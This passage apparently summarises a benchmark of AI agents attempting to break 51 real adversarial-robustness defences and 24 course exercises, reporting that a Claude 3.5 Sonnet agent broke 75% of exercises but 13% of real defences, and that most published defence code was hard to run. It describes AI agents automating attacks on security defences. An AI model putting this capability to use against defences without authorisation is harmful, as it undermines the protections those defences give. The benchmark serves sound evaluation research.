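The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 exercises from a course on evaluating robustness that were written to be easy to analyse. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and on 54% of the exercises. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much.

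These results date from March 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so they probably understate what current agents can do. They still show a gap between exercises and real code, so an agent that breaks tidy examples may fail on the messy code of an actual defence. An agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack.

Much of the difficulty comes before the attack, because neither a person nor a program can independently carry out an adaptive evaluation without first getting the defence to run. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them running, even after a few hours of work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions.
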